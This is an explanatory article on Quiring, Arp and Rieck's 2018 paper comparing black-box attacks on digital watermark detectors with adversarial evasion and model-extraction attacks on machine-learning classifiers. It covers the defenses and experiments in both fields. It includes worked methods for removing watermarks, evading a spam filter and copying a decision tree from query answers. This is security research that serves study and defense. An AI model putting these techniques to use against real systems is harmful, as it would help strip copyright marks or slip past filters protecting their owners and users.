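# "Forgotten Siblings": Quiring, Arp and Rieck on attacks against machine learning and digital watermarking

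## Two separate fields: attacks on watermark detectors and on classifiers before 2017

*Forgotten Siblings* (2018), by Erwin Quiring, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck of the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany, is a computer-security paper about two kinds of attack that researchers had long studied separately. One targets classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into classes. The other targets watermark detectors, programs that check whether an image, a recording or a film carries a hidden mark. Quiring, Arp and Rieck argued that an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers faces much the same problem in both cases, so each field could borrow the other's defenses. When they wrote, watermarking researchers had been working on such attacks for about twenty years and machine-learning researchers for a little over ten.

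### Watermarks and detectors

A digital watermark is a pattern hidden in a file, too faint for people to notice and hard to separate from the content. Owners use watermarks to protect copyright, show that a file is authentic and trace illegal copies. The mark has to survive ordinary handling such as compression and noise removal. A watermark detector holds the secret pattern, or the secret key that generates it, and checks whether a file contains the mark. Sometimes the public also has the detector. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues give the example of the DVD copyright system in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (2017).

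The simplest way to embed a watermark in an image is to add it to the pixel values. Quiring (2021) describes this scheme in the doctoral thesis *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*. If the image is a list of pixel values x and the watermark is a random-looking list v of the same length, the marked image is x + v. The detector multiplies each pixel of an image by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. It reports a watermark if this sum, called the correlation, exceeds a fixed threshold.

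Suppose an image has four pixels, (10, 10, 10, 10), the watermark pattern is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the detection threshold is 2. Before marking, the correlation is 10 − 10 + 10 − 10 = 0, so the detector finds no watermark. Adding the pattern gives the marked image (11, 9, 11, 9), whose correlation is 11 − 9 + 11 − 9 = 4. This is above the threshold, although each pixel has changed by only one grey level.

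Every four-pixel image is also a point in four-dimensional space. The points with a correlation of exactly 2 form a flat surface that separates marked images from unmarked ones. This surface is called the decision boundary. It is perpendicular to v, so anyone who finds its orientation also knows the pattern, except for its strength.

### What yes-or-no answers give away

In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot see inside the system. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described such an attack on watermarks in a 1997 paper on public watermarks and tampering. In *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998), Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk asked more generally whether someone could deduce the secret from the behavior of a publicly available black-box detector, and how much work that would take.

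An attacker can easily recover the secret pattern of a correlation detector with a method that became known as the sensitivity attack. The attacker changes one component of the signal at a time and checks whether the detector's answer changes. In the four-pixel example, the attacker starts from the marked image (11, 9, 11, 9) and lowers the first pixel until the detector stops reporting a mark, which happens at (9, 9, 11, 9), where the correlation is exactly 2. From this image, the attacker raises each pixel by one in turn, restoring it before trying the next. The detector answers yes, no, yes, no, so the signs of the secret pattern are plus, minus, plus, minus.

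The attacker can now subtract half the pattern from the marked image. The result, (10.5, 9.5, 10.5, 9.5), has a correlation of 2 and no longer triggers the detector. Each pixel has moved by only half a level, while the first crude step moved one pixel by two. The attacker can also add the pattern to another picture and pass it off as marked. Quiring and colleagues distinguish oracle attacks from watermark estimation. An oracle attack uses the detector's answers to change a marked file until the detector no longer finds the mark. Watermark estimation recovers the secret pattern, which allows both removal and forgery.

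*New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges and traced the whole family of attacks to one weakness, the attacker's unlimited access to the detector. Many detectors, however, have curved boundaries, and a few probes around one point reveal only the local slope. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) presented an attack that handles such boundaries and needs only the detector's binary output.

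The attacker wants the smallest change t that takes a marked image y out of the detection region. If g is the score that the detector computes internally, the task is to minimize the squared length of t subject to g(y + t) being at or below the threshold. The attacker never sees g and so cannot follow its slope. What the attacker can measure is distance. Along any chosen direction, there is a point where the answer flips from yes to no, and bisection finds it: test the midpoint between a "yes" point and a "no" point, keep the half that contains the flip, and repeat. Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, spell out the rest:

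1. Pick a random direction, find the boundary along it by bisection, and record the squared distance from the marked image.
2. Nudge one component of the direction slightly, find the boundary again, and record how much the squared distance has changed. Do this for every component. The changes together give the gradient, the direction in which the distance grows fastest.
3. Step the opposite way. If the new boundary point is not closer to the marked image, shorten the step and try again.
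4. Stop if the image is good enough. Otherwise start another round from the new direction.

The full Newton's method also uses the curvature of the function, but Comesaña and Pérez-González left that out to save computation. On a flat boundary, one round is enough. In *Fraternal Twins*, the 2017 preprint of the 2018 paper, Quiring, Arp and Rieck note that the attack is guaranteed to find the best solution only when the boundary is convex, though it has also defeated schemes with polynomial and fractal boundaries. The attack needs many queries because each component of the image requires its own bisection. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 components, so a full round takes millions of calls to the detector.

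### The contests

Watermarking researchers tested such attacks in public and scored them by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how close two images are. Higher values mean the images are closer. For pixel values from 0 to 255, PSNR equals 10 log₁₀(255²/E), where E is the average squared difference per pixel. Changing every pixel by one level gives about 48 dB, and a PSNR of 30 dB means a typical error of about eight levels.

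The first Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest ran from December 2005 to June 2006. Participants received three marked images and access to an online detector. According to Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, an attacked image had to keep a PSNR of at least 30 dB, and the highest average PSNR over the three images won. The organizers kept the watermarking scheme secret for the first three months, then published it. They also capped daily queries at the start.

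Craver's team won the first phase with 39.22 dB by working out the scheme before attacking the images. They submitted badly damaged pictures to find out what kinds of damage the detector tolerated. It still detected the mark in one picture with a PSNR of under 4 dB, which suggested that the mark was in the frequency coefficients of 8-by-8-pixel blocks. They then erased the mark from the first image by amplifying four of its roughly 49,000 coefficients. By their account, guesses based on knowledge of the usual designs took dozens of queries, while a generic algorithm took hundreds or thousands.

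Andreas Westfeld won the second phase with 58.07 dB, using a sensitivity attack. *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest*, by the organizers Piva and Barni (2007), reports that this type of attack was the most successful. Comesaña and Pérez-González did not compete, because one of them sat on the steering committee, but they ran the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack on the same images and reached 56.3 to 58.2 dB in a single round. Those figures need some care, because the pair had first found the secret key through nine days of exhaustive search and could then query a copy of the detector without limit on their own machines, which no contestant in the first phase could do. Shorter attacks gave lower image quality. Using 4,096 gradient components was enough for more than 40 dB, and another researcher, John Earl, got 35 to 38 dB from slightly more than 1,500 detector calls. When a reviewer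 copied the three attacked images out of the article's PDF, the watermark became detectable again in two of them, and a smoothing filter made it detectable in all three.

A second contest used a stronger scheme, Broken Arrows, and had three episodes, which Quiring and colleagues describe as representing increasingly strong attackers. In the first episode, participants had three images and 30 queries a day. The second removed the daily limit. In the third, participants had the published scheme and 10,000 images carrying the same mark.

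### Detectors that watch for attacks

The first countermeasures were meant to make the detector's boundary harder to infer. Venkatesan and Jakubowski, in *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (2005), had the detector use secret coin flips to pick subsets of the data, run a correlation test on each and take the median. Others gave the boundary a fractal shape, so that no finite set of known points would determine it. Tondi and colleagues judged both defenses ineffective. An attacker can average out the randomness by repeating queries, and can replace a fractal surface with the smooth envelope around it. Intricate boundaries also tend to make the detector worse at detecting watermarks. Cryptographic detectors that reveal only the final yes or no did not help either, because the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack needs nothing more than that answer.

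Researchers then turned to stateful defenses, which examine the sequence of queries instead of each query alone. Ilaria Venturini had proposed one in 2005, using a form of hashing that gives similar inputs similar codes. The line of work most important to the later story began in 2014, when Mauro Barni, Pedro Comesaña-Alfaro, Fernando Pérez-González and Benedetta Tondi added a second detector on top of the first. This "metadetector" leaves the watermark test unchanged and decides only whether an attack is under way. If so, the system can ban the user or switch to a more complicated test.

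They proposed two versions of the defense. The closeness-to-the-boundary defense counts how many queries fall within a margin around the decision boundary, since an attacker has to send queries there and an honest user rarely does. The other version looks for line searches such as bisection, which test points along a straight line. It assumes more about the attacker, but Tondi and colleagues point out that virtually all oracle attacks use line searches.

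The early line-search version assumed that a batch of queries came either entirely from honest users or entirely from an attacker who did not know about the metadetector. The 2017 paper dropped that assumption and let the attacker mix in decoy queries that imitate honest use. In the experiments, the metadetector still found attacks reliably when only a few real attack queries were mixed with the decoys. However, the theory treats honest queries as statistically independent signals with a known, bell-shaped distribution, and real queries don't always fit that model. For example, a photographer might submit ten edits of one picture. The approach also requires the owner to run the detector, as on a website, so it offers little protection for a detector inside a player that the attacker has at home.

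### Attacks on classifiers

A classifier also has a decision boundary, but it comes from training data rather than a secret key. Two types of attack on trained classifiers are relevant here. An evasion attack changes an input slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Model extraction reconstructs a learned model from its responses to queries.

In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how a sender can evade a spam filter by changing the words it relies on. In another paper that year, they considered an attacker who sees only the predicted class. According to Quiring and colleagues, such an attacker can use a line search on the classifier's binary outputs to find the decision boundary, much as watermark attackers had been doing since the 1990s.

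Much of the work that followed gave the attacker more information. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to move an input toward and across the boundary, which requires a numerical score from the classifier or a good substitute for it. They also noted that the changed input may have to resemble genuine members of the class it is meant to join, as well as cross the boundary. In the same year Christian Szegedy and colleagues found small changes to images that made neural networks misclassify them, using an optimization problem that weighs the size of the change against the network's output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A typical case from later work is a handwritten 5 that a network classifies as an 8 after a few pixels have changed.

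In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked neural networks in the black-box setting. Their attacker queries the hidden system and trains a substitute model to imitate its answers, then refines the substitute with more queries from regions where it is least certain. With full access to the substitute, the attacker can use its gradients to construct an adversarial example and submit that to the real system. This works because of transferability, which means that an input that misleads one model will probably mislead another that has learned the same task.

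In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from commercial prediction services, which host models online and return predictions to customers. Some services returned confidence scores along with the class, which made extraction much easier. For decision trees, the scores helped the attacker tell one branch from another. An attacker can use a stolen model as the substitute in an evasion attack, and the model may also leak private information about the people in the training data.

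By 2017, machine-learning researchers had their own black-box attacks. But Quiring and colleagues observed that machine-learning research had concentrated on attackers with inside knowledge, while watermarking researchers had studied the black-box case at length. Quiring and colleagues knew of no machine-learning work that examined sequences of queries for signs of an attack.

The two fields were never completely separate. In 2013 Barni and Pérez-González, both from watermarking, called for a single study of adversaries across signal processing in a conference paper titled *Coping with the Enemy*. They called this study adversarial signal processing. In their 2017 paper with Tondi and colleagues, they list forensics, biometric authentication, intrusion detection and spam filtering among the areas concerned, and state that the metadetectors would suit any yes-or-no decision open to oracle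 attacks. However, they tested the metadetectors only on watermarks.

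## The argument of 2017 and 2018: one problem under two names

Erwin Quiring worked on watermarks before working with Konrad Rieck. In *On the Combination of Randomized Thresholds and Non-Parametric Boundaries* (2014), Quiring and Schöttle combined two existing defenses to protect watermarks against sensitivity attacks. Rieck then supervised Quiring's doctorate in Braunschweig, where they and Daniel Arp compared such attacks with attacks on classifiers. Their preprint, *Fraternal Twins*, appeared in March 2017. The revised paper, *Forgotten Siblings*, followed in 2018 at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy.

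The preprint had two experiments. One applied a machine-learning defense to watermarking, and the other applied a watermarking defense to machine learning. The 2018 version added a third experiment, which used a machine-learning attack against a watermark detector, and a section on how the fields differ. It also narrowed the formal claim. The preprint covered systems that return a numerical score as well as systems that return only a class, and it used the same symbol for a classifier and a detector. The 2018 paper uses separate symbols and defines both systems by their yes-or-no answers. This definition suits watermarking, where there is rarely a reason to reveal the detector's score.

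### Two spaces, each cut in two

A classifier works on a list of numbers, such as word counts or pixel values, that describes an email, a program or a picture. All possible lists of N numbers make up the feature space, F. A watermark detector also works on a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the samples of a recording, and these lists make up the media space, M. Some watermarking schemes first convert the image into frequencies, but the result is still a list of numbers. Quiring and colleagues therefore treat F and M as the same kind of space, even if F describes malware and M describes music.

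The classifier is a function f that assigns −1 or 1 to every point in F. The detector is a function g that does the same in M, with 1 meaning "watermark found". Each function has a decision boundary that divides its space into two regions. The "watermark found" region must include compressed and denoised copies of a marked image, much as a digit classifier's region for 5 must include many people's handwriting.

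A learning algorithm places a classifier's boundary to separate the training examples, while a watermark designer can choose the detector's boundary more freely, as long as the detector finds the mark reliably. "Forgotten Siblings" argues that this difference does not matter once the boundary is fixed and the attacker can only submit points and read the answers.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

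In an evasion attack, the attacker starts from an input x and looks for a change t that gives the class y* the attacker wants:

minimize d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y*

Here d(t) measures the size of the change, for example by its squared length. In an oracle attack, the attacker starts from a marked image x̃ and wants the answer "no watermark":

minimize d(t) subject to g(x̃ + t) = −1

Quiring and colleagues call the two problems equivalent. The second problem becomes the first when g is replaced with f and the marked image is replaced with the input to be misclassified.

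In the four-pixel example, the marked image (11, 9, 11, 9) has a correlation of 4, and the attacker has to lower it to the threshold of 2. Each pixel has a weight of 1 or −1, so the sizes of the four pixel changes must add up to at least 2. Changing only one pixel gives a squared length of 2² = 4, while spreading the change evenly gives 4 × 0.5² = 1. The smallest change that works is therefore (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

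Suppose the same four numbers are word frequencies in an email, per thousand words, and a linear spam filter gives the words the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. The first and third words are typical of spam, and the others of ordinary mail. The filter blocks any message with a score above 2. A message with frequencies (11, 9, 11, 9) scores 4 and needs the same change as the image. If the message is 2,000 words long, the spammer removes one use of each spam word and adds one use of each ordinary word. The score falls to 2, so the filter lets the message through.

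For any linear rule with weights w, score s and threshold η, the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold is

t = −(s − η) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The formula also explains why such changes can be hard to notice. In a large image, thousands of tiny pixel changes can each push the score in the same direction.

An attacker with black-box access doesn't know w and has to work out the change from the system's outputs. One option is to search directly on the real system. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack does this for watermarks, and Quiring and colleagues note that it can also be used against a classifier by replacing g with f. They also suggest the reverse, using genetic programming to search for unmarked versions of an image. Dang, Huang and Chang had shown in 2017 that this method, which repeatedly alters candidate inputs and keeps the promising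 ones, can evade classifiers even when the system returns only a class. Having more than two classes makes little difference, since the attacker still needs to cross only one boundary into the desired class.

The other option is to attack a substitute model first, as Papernot and colleagues did with classifiers. In the 2018 paper, Quiring, Arp and Rieck proposed the same approach for watermark detectors and tested it in the added experiment.

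### Copying a model, recovering a watermark

The second pairing matches model extraction with watermark estimation. In both cases, the attacker wants a copy that gives the same answers as the original. For a classifier, Quiring and colleagues adapt a measure from Tramèr's work on extraction. They take a set U of inputs, for instance chosen uniformly at random, and compute the share on which the original f and the copy f̂ disagree:

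(1/|U|) Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)) → 0

Here d is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ. The formula for watermarks is the same, with g in place of f.

Attackers in both fields commonly use line search to find points on the boundary, then calculate the model or the pattern from them. In the preprint's description of this method for a linear classifier, the attacker starts from a fixed input and moves one feature at a time until the answer changes. The shorter the distance to the boundary, the larger the feature's weight. In the four-pixel case, the attacker can start from the unmarked image (10, 10, 10, 10), which has a correlation of 0. Raising the first pixel by 2 reaches the boundary, and so does lowering the second pixel by 2. The distances are equal and the directions are opposite, so the weights have the same size and opposite signs. If the first weight were 2 and the starting correlation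 were still 0, raising the first pixel by 1 would reach the boundary.

Watermarking researchers had already studied how many queries this method needs. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin calculate that K steps of binary search shrink an interval of width A to A/2ᴷ. Ten steps narrow a range of 256 grey levels to a quarter of a level. Finding L boundary points takes K × L queries, or 40 for four pixels at ten steps each. Their earlier algorithm in *New sensitivity analysis attack* needs at most n + 1 operations for a signal with n components. In the preprint, Quiring and colleagues remark that El Choubassi and Moulin's work comes very close to what Lowd and Meek had done for classifiers.

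The disagreement formula fits watermarks less well than it fits classifiers. For example, a detector might check images of 512 by 512 pixels for a pattern with equal numbers of +1 and −1, using a threshold halfway between the correlations of a marked and an unmarked image, as in the small example. An image of random pixels would set off this detector only about once in 4,000 tries, so a "copy" that always reports "no watermark" would disagree with the original on about 0.025 percent of random inputs, although it contains no information about the pattern. Quiring's 2021 thesis uses a stricter condition, which requires the two detectors to agree on every input.

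### Defenses that could change fields

If attackers in both fields work at a decision boundary, a defense that hinders them in one field might also help in the other. Quiring and colleagues sorted nine defenses into three families and marked which ones could transfer to the other field.

| Family | Defense | Already in use in | Could move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Several classifiers or detectors, each using a random part of the input | Both fields | Already shared |
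| Randomization | Random answers near the boundary | Watermarking | Machine learning |
| Randomization | Several watermark patterns, with only the closest one applied | Watermarking | Machine learning |
| Complex boundaries | Non-linear boundaries | Both fields, in different forms | Either field |
| Complex boundaries | A two-class model combined with a model of normal inputs | Machine learning | Watermarking |
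| Complex boundaries | Small indents in the boundary, called snake traps | Watermarking | Machine learning |
| Stateful analysis | Counting queries near the boundary | Watermarking | Machine learning |
| Stateful analysis | Detecting line searches | Watermarking | Machine learning |
| Stateful analysis | Hashing that gives similar queries similar codes | Watermarking | Machine learning |

Six of the nine defenses existed only in watermarking and one only in machine learning. This is partly because the table covers defenses that hinder a black-box attacker and leaves out adversarial training, a leading machine-learning defense in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data.

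Both fields had independently developed the same form of randomization. Machine-learning researchers trained several classifiers on random subsets of the features and combined their outputs. Venkatesan and Jakubowski did much the same with random subsets of a marked signal. In both cases, the attacker can't be sure that a particular feature or pixel affects the output. Broken Arrows, the scheme from the second watermarking contest, uses several watermark patterns and applies whichever is closest to the image. This makes it harder to find the secret by comparing many marked images. A classifier could similarly keep several models and select one based on the input.

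Watermarking researchers had already found a weakness in randomized boundaries. Suppose the four-pixel detector outputs yes when the correlation is above 3, no when it is below 1, and the result of a coin flip in between. The attacker submits each test image 20 times. An image in the coin-flip zone would produce 20 yeses in a row about once in a million tries, so such a run almost certainly means that the correlation is above 3. The attacker can then use bisection to locate the surface where the correlation is exactly 3. That surface is parallel to the original boundary and reveals the same secret pattern. The attack needs up to 20 times as many queries, but the defense does not prevent it.

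More generally, an attacker can look for the surface on which a randomized detector gives a positive result with some fixed probability p. Quiring and colleagues call this surface the p-boundary and warn that it could undermine randomized classifiers as well. The underlying result comes from El Choubassi and Moulin's *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009), which gives a general procedure for reducing a randomized detector to an equivalent deterministic one and concludes that the randomized version has the same weaknesses. Randomization also makes the detector somewhat less accurate.

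The two fields had made boundaries complex for different reasons. Machine-learning researchers tried to enclose the training data tightly. A malware author then has to produce a program that resembles harmless software, because a strange program can no longer pass just by falling on the right side of a line. Watermarking researchers tried to make the boundary hard to trace. Mansour and Tewfik, in *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries*, made an ordinary detector's boundary fractal with little effect on detection performance. Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas, who designed Broken Arrows, added the snake traps to stop attackers from taking random walks along the boundary.

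Such changes could suit classifiers because the new boundary stays close to the old one, so most inputs keep their class. But an attacker can often follow a smooth approximation of the irregular surface. According to Quiring, this also defeats the combination of random and irregular boundaries from the 2014 paper with Schöttle. According to the preprint, a very detailed boundary may also overfit the training data and create new ways to evade the classifier.

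For stateful analysis, Quiring and colleagues write the protected detector as

gₘ(xₜ) = ψ(g(xₜ), m(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₗ))

The metadetector m examines the current query xₜ and the l queries before it. If m finds no attack, ψ returns the ordinary answer g(xₜ). Otherwise ψ can return a misleading answer or block the user. Replacing the watermark detector g with the classifier f gives the same defense for machine learning, without retraining. Watermarking researchers moved from randomized and irregular boundaries to stateful defenses, and Quiring and colleagues present that move as guidance for machine learning.

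### Differences the paper concedes

Some watermarking schemes replace a flat boundary with an entirely different one, such as a polynomial surface. A classifier's boundary can't be replaced so freely, because it has to fit the training data. With an arbitrary new surface, a spam filter could misclassify ordinary mail. Defenses that stay close to the existing boundary are therefore easier to transfer to machine learning.

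The white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the inside of the system, does not carry over to watermarking either. In machine learning, an attacker who has the model or part of its training data still has to work out a successful change. In watermarking, Quiring and colleagues argue, an attacker who knows the pattern or has the original image has already won. The contrast is strongest for neural networks and weaker for linear classifiers, because someone who knows a linear classifier's weights can calculate the smallest successful change in one step, just as someone who knows a simple watermark can subtract it.

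Some attacks also exist in only one field. An attacker can expose a watermark by averaging thousands of images that carry the same added pattern, which blurs the pictures together and leaves the pattern visible. In machine learning, an attacker can poison a classifier by tampering with its training data. The paper treats poisoning as impossible in watermarking. That is true of detectors built around a secret key, but not of detectors that are trained neural networks.

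### How much the shared equations show

Any system that answers yes or no fits the minimization problem, so the fit alone is weak evidence of a special relationship between classifiers and watermark detectors. Mauro Barni had made the general point more than four years before the preprint, in a keynote talk in Tenerife, *Adversary-aware signal processing* (Barni, 2012). Barni listed spam filtering, fingerprint recognition, camera identification and watermark detection as examples of the same binary decision, wrote Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters as a minimization with an unknown decision function, and admitted having been surprised that a field called adversarial machine learning existed. The following year, Barni and Pérez-González proposed a common framework that included adversarial machine learning and centered on flipping a binary decision at minimal cost.

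The 2018 paper cites this 2013 work but claims to expose "previously unknown similarities". That claim is too strong for the pairing of evasion and oracle attacks. The newer contributions are the pairing of model extraction with watermark estimation, the detailed table of defenses and the experiments.

The equations also fit systems on which these attacks fail. A password checker returns yes or no, and an attacker might want the smallest change that turns a wrong password into the right one. But a guess with seven of eight letters correct gets the same "no" as a guess with none correct, so the answers do not guide the search. Lowercase letters alone allow about 209 billion possibilities. Barni similarly observed that an impostor can gradually improve a fake fingerprint if the system reveals a matching score, but not if it reveals only yes or no.

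Watermark removal and classifier evasion are easier because the attacker usually has an example on each side of the boundary. An attacker with a marked image can produce an unmarked one by painting it grey, and a spammer has both spam and ordinary mail. Bisection can start from such a pair. The boundary must also be regular enough for the attacker to find a useful direction from nearby measurements. A neural network's boundary may bend in many places, so a search that works perfectly on a flat watermark boundary may produce a larger change than necessary.

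The equations also leave out the step of turning numbers back into real objects. A list of pixel values is already an image, apart from rounding, but a changed list of malware features may not correspond to any working program. Quiring devoted much of the thesis to this problem. The equations also omit the number of queries, although the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack needs few against a model with ten features and many against one that takes large photographs as input.

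Whether a defense transfers depends on honest users' queries as well as attackers'. A watermark designer can put the threshold in a wide gap between marked and unmarked images. In the four-pixel example, the correlations are 4 and 0, and the threshold is 2. Honest queries then rarely come near the boundary, so many queries near it are a clear sign of an attack. A classifier may have no such gap. A bank's loan model, for instance, may receive many applications close to its cutoff, and a defense that counts queries near the boundary could mistake those applicants for attackers.

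## Three experiments in carrying attacks and defenses across

Quiring and colleagues tested their argument in both directions, starting with the attack they had added for the 2018 version.

### A neural network that imitates Broken Arrows

The attack targeted Broken Arrows, the scheme from the second Break Our Watermarking System contest. The contest ran between July 2007 and April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *break our watermarking system 2nd ed* page. In *Broken Arrows* (2008), Furon and Bas report testing the scheme on 2,000 images. They embedded the mark at a PSNR of 43 dB, a typical change of just under two grey levels per pixel, and kept false alarms below 3 in a million.

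Gesny and Giboulot (2026) describe the scheme in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* A wavelet transform turns the image into numbers that describe its coarse shapes and fine details. The scheme then uses a secret key to condense many of these numbers into a much shorter list, r. In the version that Quiring and colleagues attacked, r has 256 entries, and the key also defines 30 secret directions in this 256-dimensional space. To mark an image, the scheme picks the direction closest to r and moves r toward it, as far from the detection boundary as it can. It then converts the change back into pixels.

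The detector measures the angle θ between r and the chosen direction k, where k has length 1:

cos θ = |r · k| / ‖r‖

The detector reports a watermark if the angle between r and k is small enough, so the points that pass this test form a cone around k. An attacker can't remove the mark by lowering the image's contrast, because that shortens r without changing its direction. The cones can be surprisingly wide because two random directions in 256 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 30 cones that each extend about 71 degrees from their axes, the detector produces only 3 false alarms per million unmarked images.

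With 30 cones, the decision boundary is not flat, so Quiring and colleagues chose a neural network as the substitute model. They trained it on 40,000 grayscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, half of them marked with the same key, and used another 24,000 to prevent overfitting. The network received only the high-frequency numbers from each image, because Broken Arrows hides its mark there.

The attacker then changes a marked image until the substitute no longer finds the mark. If z is the list of high-frequency numbers, t the change and F̂ the substitute's score, the task is to

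minimize c‖z + t‖² + F̂(z + t)

The constant c balances the two terms. The first measures how much fine detail remains in the attacked image, whereas the general formula for an oracle attack measures the size of the change. The attacker follows the substitute's gradient until the substitute classifies the image as unmarked with high confidence, then checks the result on the real detector and resumes if the mark is still there.

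With the best combination of settings tried, the attack removed the mark from all 250 test images, with an average PSNR of 39.38 dB and a standard deviation of 5.92 dB. Random noise of similar strength removed the mark far less often. Quiring and colleagues describe the image quality as comparable to contest results, but attacks designed specifically for Broken Arrows did better.

The attacker in this experiment had a great deal of help, although Quiring and colleagues write that the attacker needs "no background information". The attacker knew which frequencies carried the mark and had 20,000 marked training images, twice as many as contestants received in the last episode. The attacker also had the unmarked original of each image, so the attack is useful only against other images that carry the same mark.

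### A less accurate substitute also works

*Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, a 2018 follow-up by Quiring and Rieck, removed the need for matching originals. They trained a new network on 13,050 marked images and 13,050 different unmarked ones, each 128 by 128 pixels, leaving out images in which the mark was especially weak. For testing, they used photographs from the Dresden Image Database and a smaller, hand-picked set of standard test pictures, which had more texture.

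| Test set | Substitute's accuracy | Marks removed | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden photographs | 86.82% | 225 of 225 | 38.79 dB |
| Hand-picked pictures | 75.45% | 225 of 225 | 35.60 dB |

These PSNR values are not directly comparable with the earlier 39.38 dB from the other study, which compares the attacked image with the unmarked original instead of the marked image. Quiring and Rieck also checked whether the network had only learned to recognize noise. They added a mark with a different key to the unmarked images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

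A substitute can be wrong about a quarter of the images and still help remove every mark, because the attacker only needs a direction that leads across the real boundary. In the four-pixel example, the secret pattern is (1, −1, 1, −1), and the attacker has to lower the correlation of (11, 9, 11, 9) from 4 to 2. Suppose the substitute has learned (1, −1, 1, 1), with the last sign wrong. Moving each pixel by one level against this pattern gives (10, 10, 10, 8), which has a correlation of 2, so the mark is gone. The best attack would have moved each pixel by half a level, so the mistake doubles the size of the change and lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

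Quiring and Rieck also tried a median filter, a standard tool for removing noise, and widened it until the mark disappeared. The filter removed every mark too, which makes the neural-network attack's 100 percent success rate less impressive. But the filter left images in worse condition. In two published examples, it reached 34.29 and 30.38 dB, while the network attack reached 35.96 and 36.07 dB. It also blurred details that the network attack preserved, such as a face.

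Quiring and Rieck tried two ways of keeping the damage small. One penalized the size of the change, and the other penalized the fine detail in the result, as in the first study. Penalizing the change gave a higher PSNR for 80 percent of the hand-picked pictures but only 54 percent of the Dresden photographs. Penalizing fine detail worked much better for some images, so they kept the better result for each image.

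### A detector that rejects strange images

The next experiment protected a watermark against the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. That attack may turn pixels grey one after another or move in a random direction to find a first point on the boundary. The resulting pictures look nothing like ordinary photographs, but Andreas Westfeld, a winner of the first contest, had noted that "the image does not have to look nice". A normal watermark detector still returns a result for such pictures.

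Battista Biggio and colleagues addressed a similar weakness in classifiers in 2015. A two-class model divides the whole feature space, including regions without training examples, and an attacker can explore those regions freely. Biggio's group added a second model that learns what normal inputs look like. Quiring and colleagues applied this idea to watermarks and called the result a 1½-class detector.

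They used a simple correlation watermark and 50 grayscale photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. For each marked photograph, they produced ordinary variations by adding or removing noise, compressing the image, and changing its brightness or contrast. The detector compares a submitted image x with the three closest variations, z₁, z₂ and z₃:

d(x) = (‖z₁ − x‖ + ‖z₂ − x‖ + ‖z₃ − x‖) / 3D

Here D is the largest possible distance between two images. If d(x) is below a threshold, the detector gives its normal answer. Otherwise, it answers at random, which spoils the attacker's measurements of the boundary.

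| Threshold | Normal variations wrongly rejected | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | — | 50 of 50 |
| 0.46 | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| 0.31 | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| 0.23 | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| 0.18 | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| 0.12 | 0.14% | 0 of 50 |
| 0.03 | 2.27% | 0 of 50 |
| 0.02 | 4.47% | 0 of 50 |

At thresholds of 0.23 and 0.18, the detector stopped every attack without rejecting any normal variation. A looser threshold let some attacks find the boundary without interference, and a tighter one rejected some legitimate copies. In the preprint, Quiring and colleagues warn that if the normal region is too small, an attacker may exploit its edge instead of the watermark boundary.

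The normal region is very large even at the settings where the defense worked. Multiplying the threshold by 255 gives the typical difference per pixel, so a threshold of 0.23 allows an image to differ from its nearest variations by about 59 grey levels. Removing a watermark usually takes a change of only a few levels, so part of the watermark boundary lies well inside the normal region. The defense worked because the attack began with crude images outside that region. An attacker who started with a blurred or compressed copy that had already lost its watermark might receive correct answers throughout. Quiring and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no such starting point and did not test an attack adapted to the defense.

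The false-alarm test was also narrow, because it used new variations of the same 50 photographs, made with the same kinds of processing as the detector's stored variations. The preprint acknowledges that other kinds of distortion could cause false alarms. An unrelated photograph would often be far from all the stored variations too, and the detector would then answer at random. This matters for a public service that must check any image a user submits.

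In 2018, Quiring and colleagues wrote that the defense also affects other oracle attacks, because many of them begin with the same search for the boundary. In his 2021 thesis, Quiring says only that the defense is likely to affect them. The later, more cautious claim fits the evidence better, since both works report results for just one attack.

### Counting queries near the boundaries of a decision tree

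The third experiment used a watermarking defense to protect a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of tests to an input. A tree for identifying flowers might first test whether the petals are shorter than 2.5 centimeters, then whether they are narrower than 1.8 centimeters. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which gives the predicted class, so each leaf covers a box-shaped region of the feature space.

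Florian Tramèr and colleagues had copied such trees from the online service BigML, using its confidence scores to tell leaves apart. The attacker starts with one flower and varies only the petal length. When the score changes, the input has entered another leaf, and a binary search finds the exact length where this happens. The attacker repeats the search for every feature and every new leaf until the whole tree is known.

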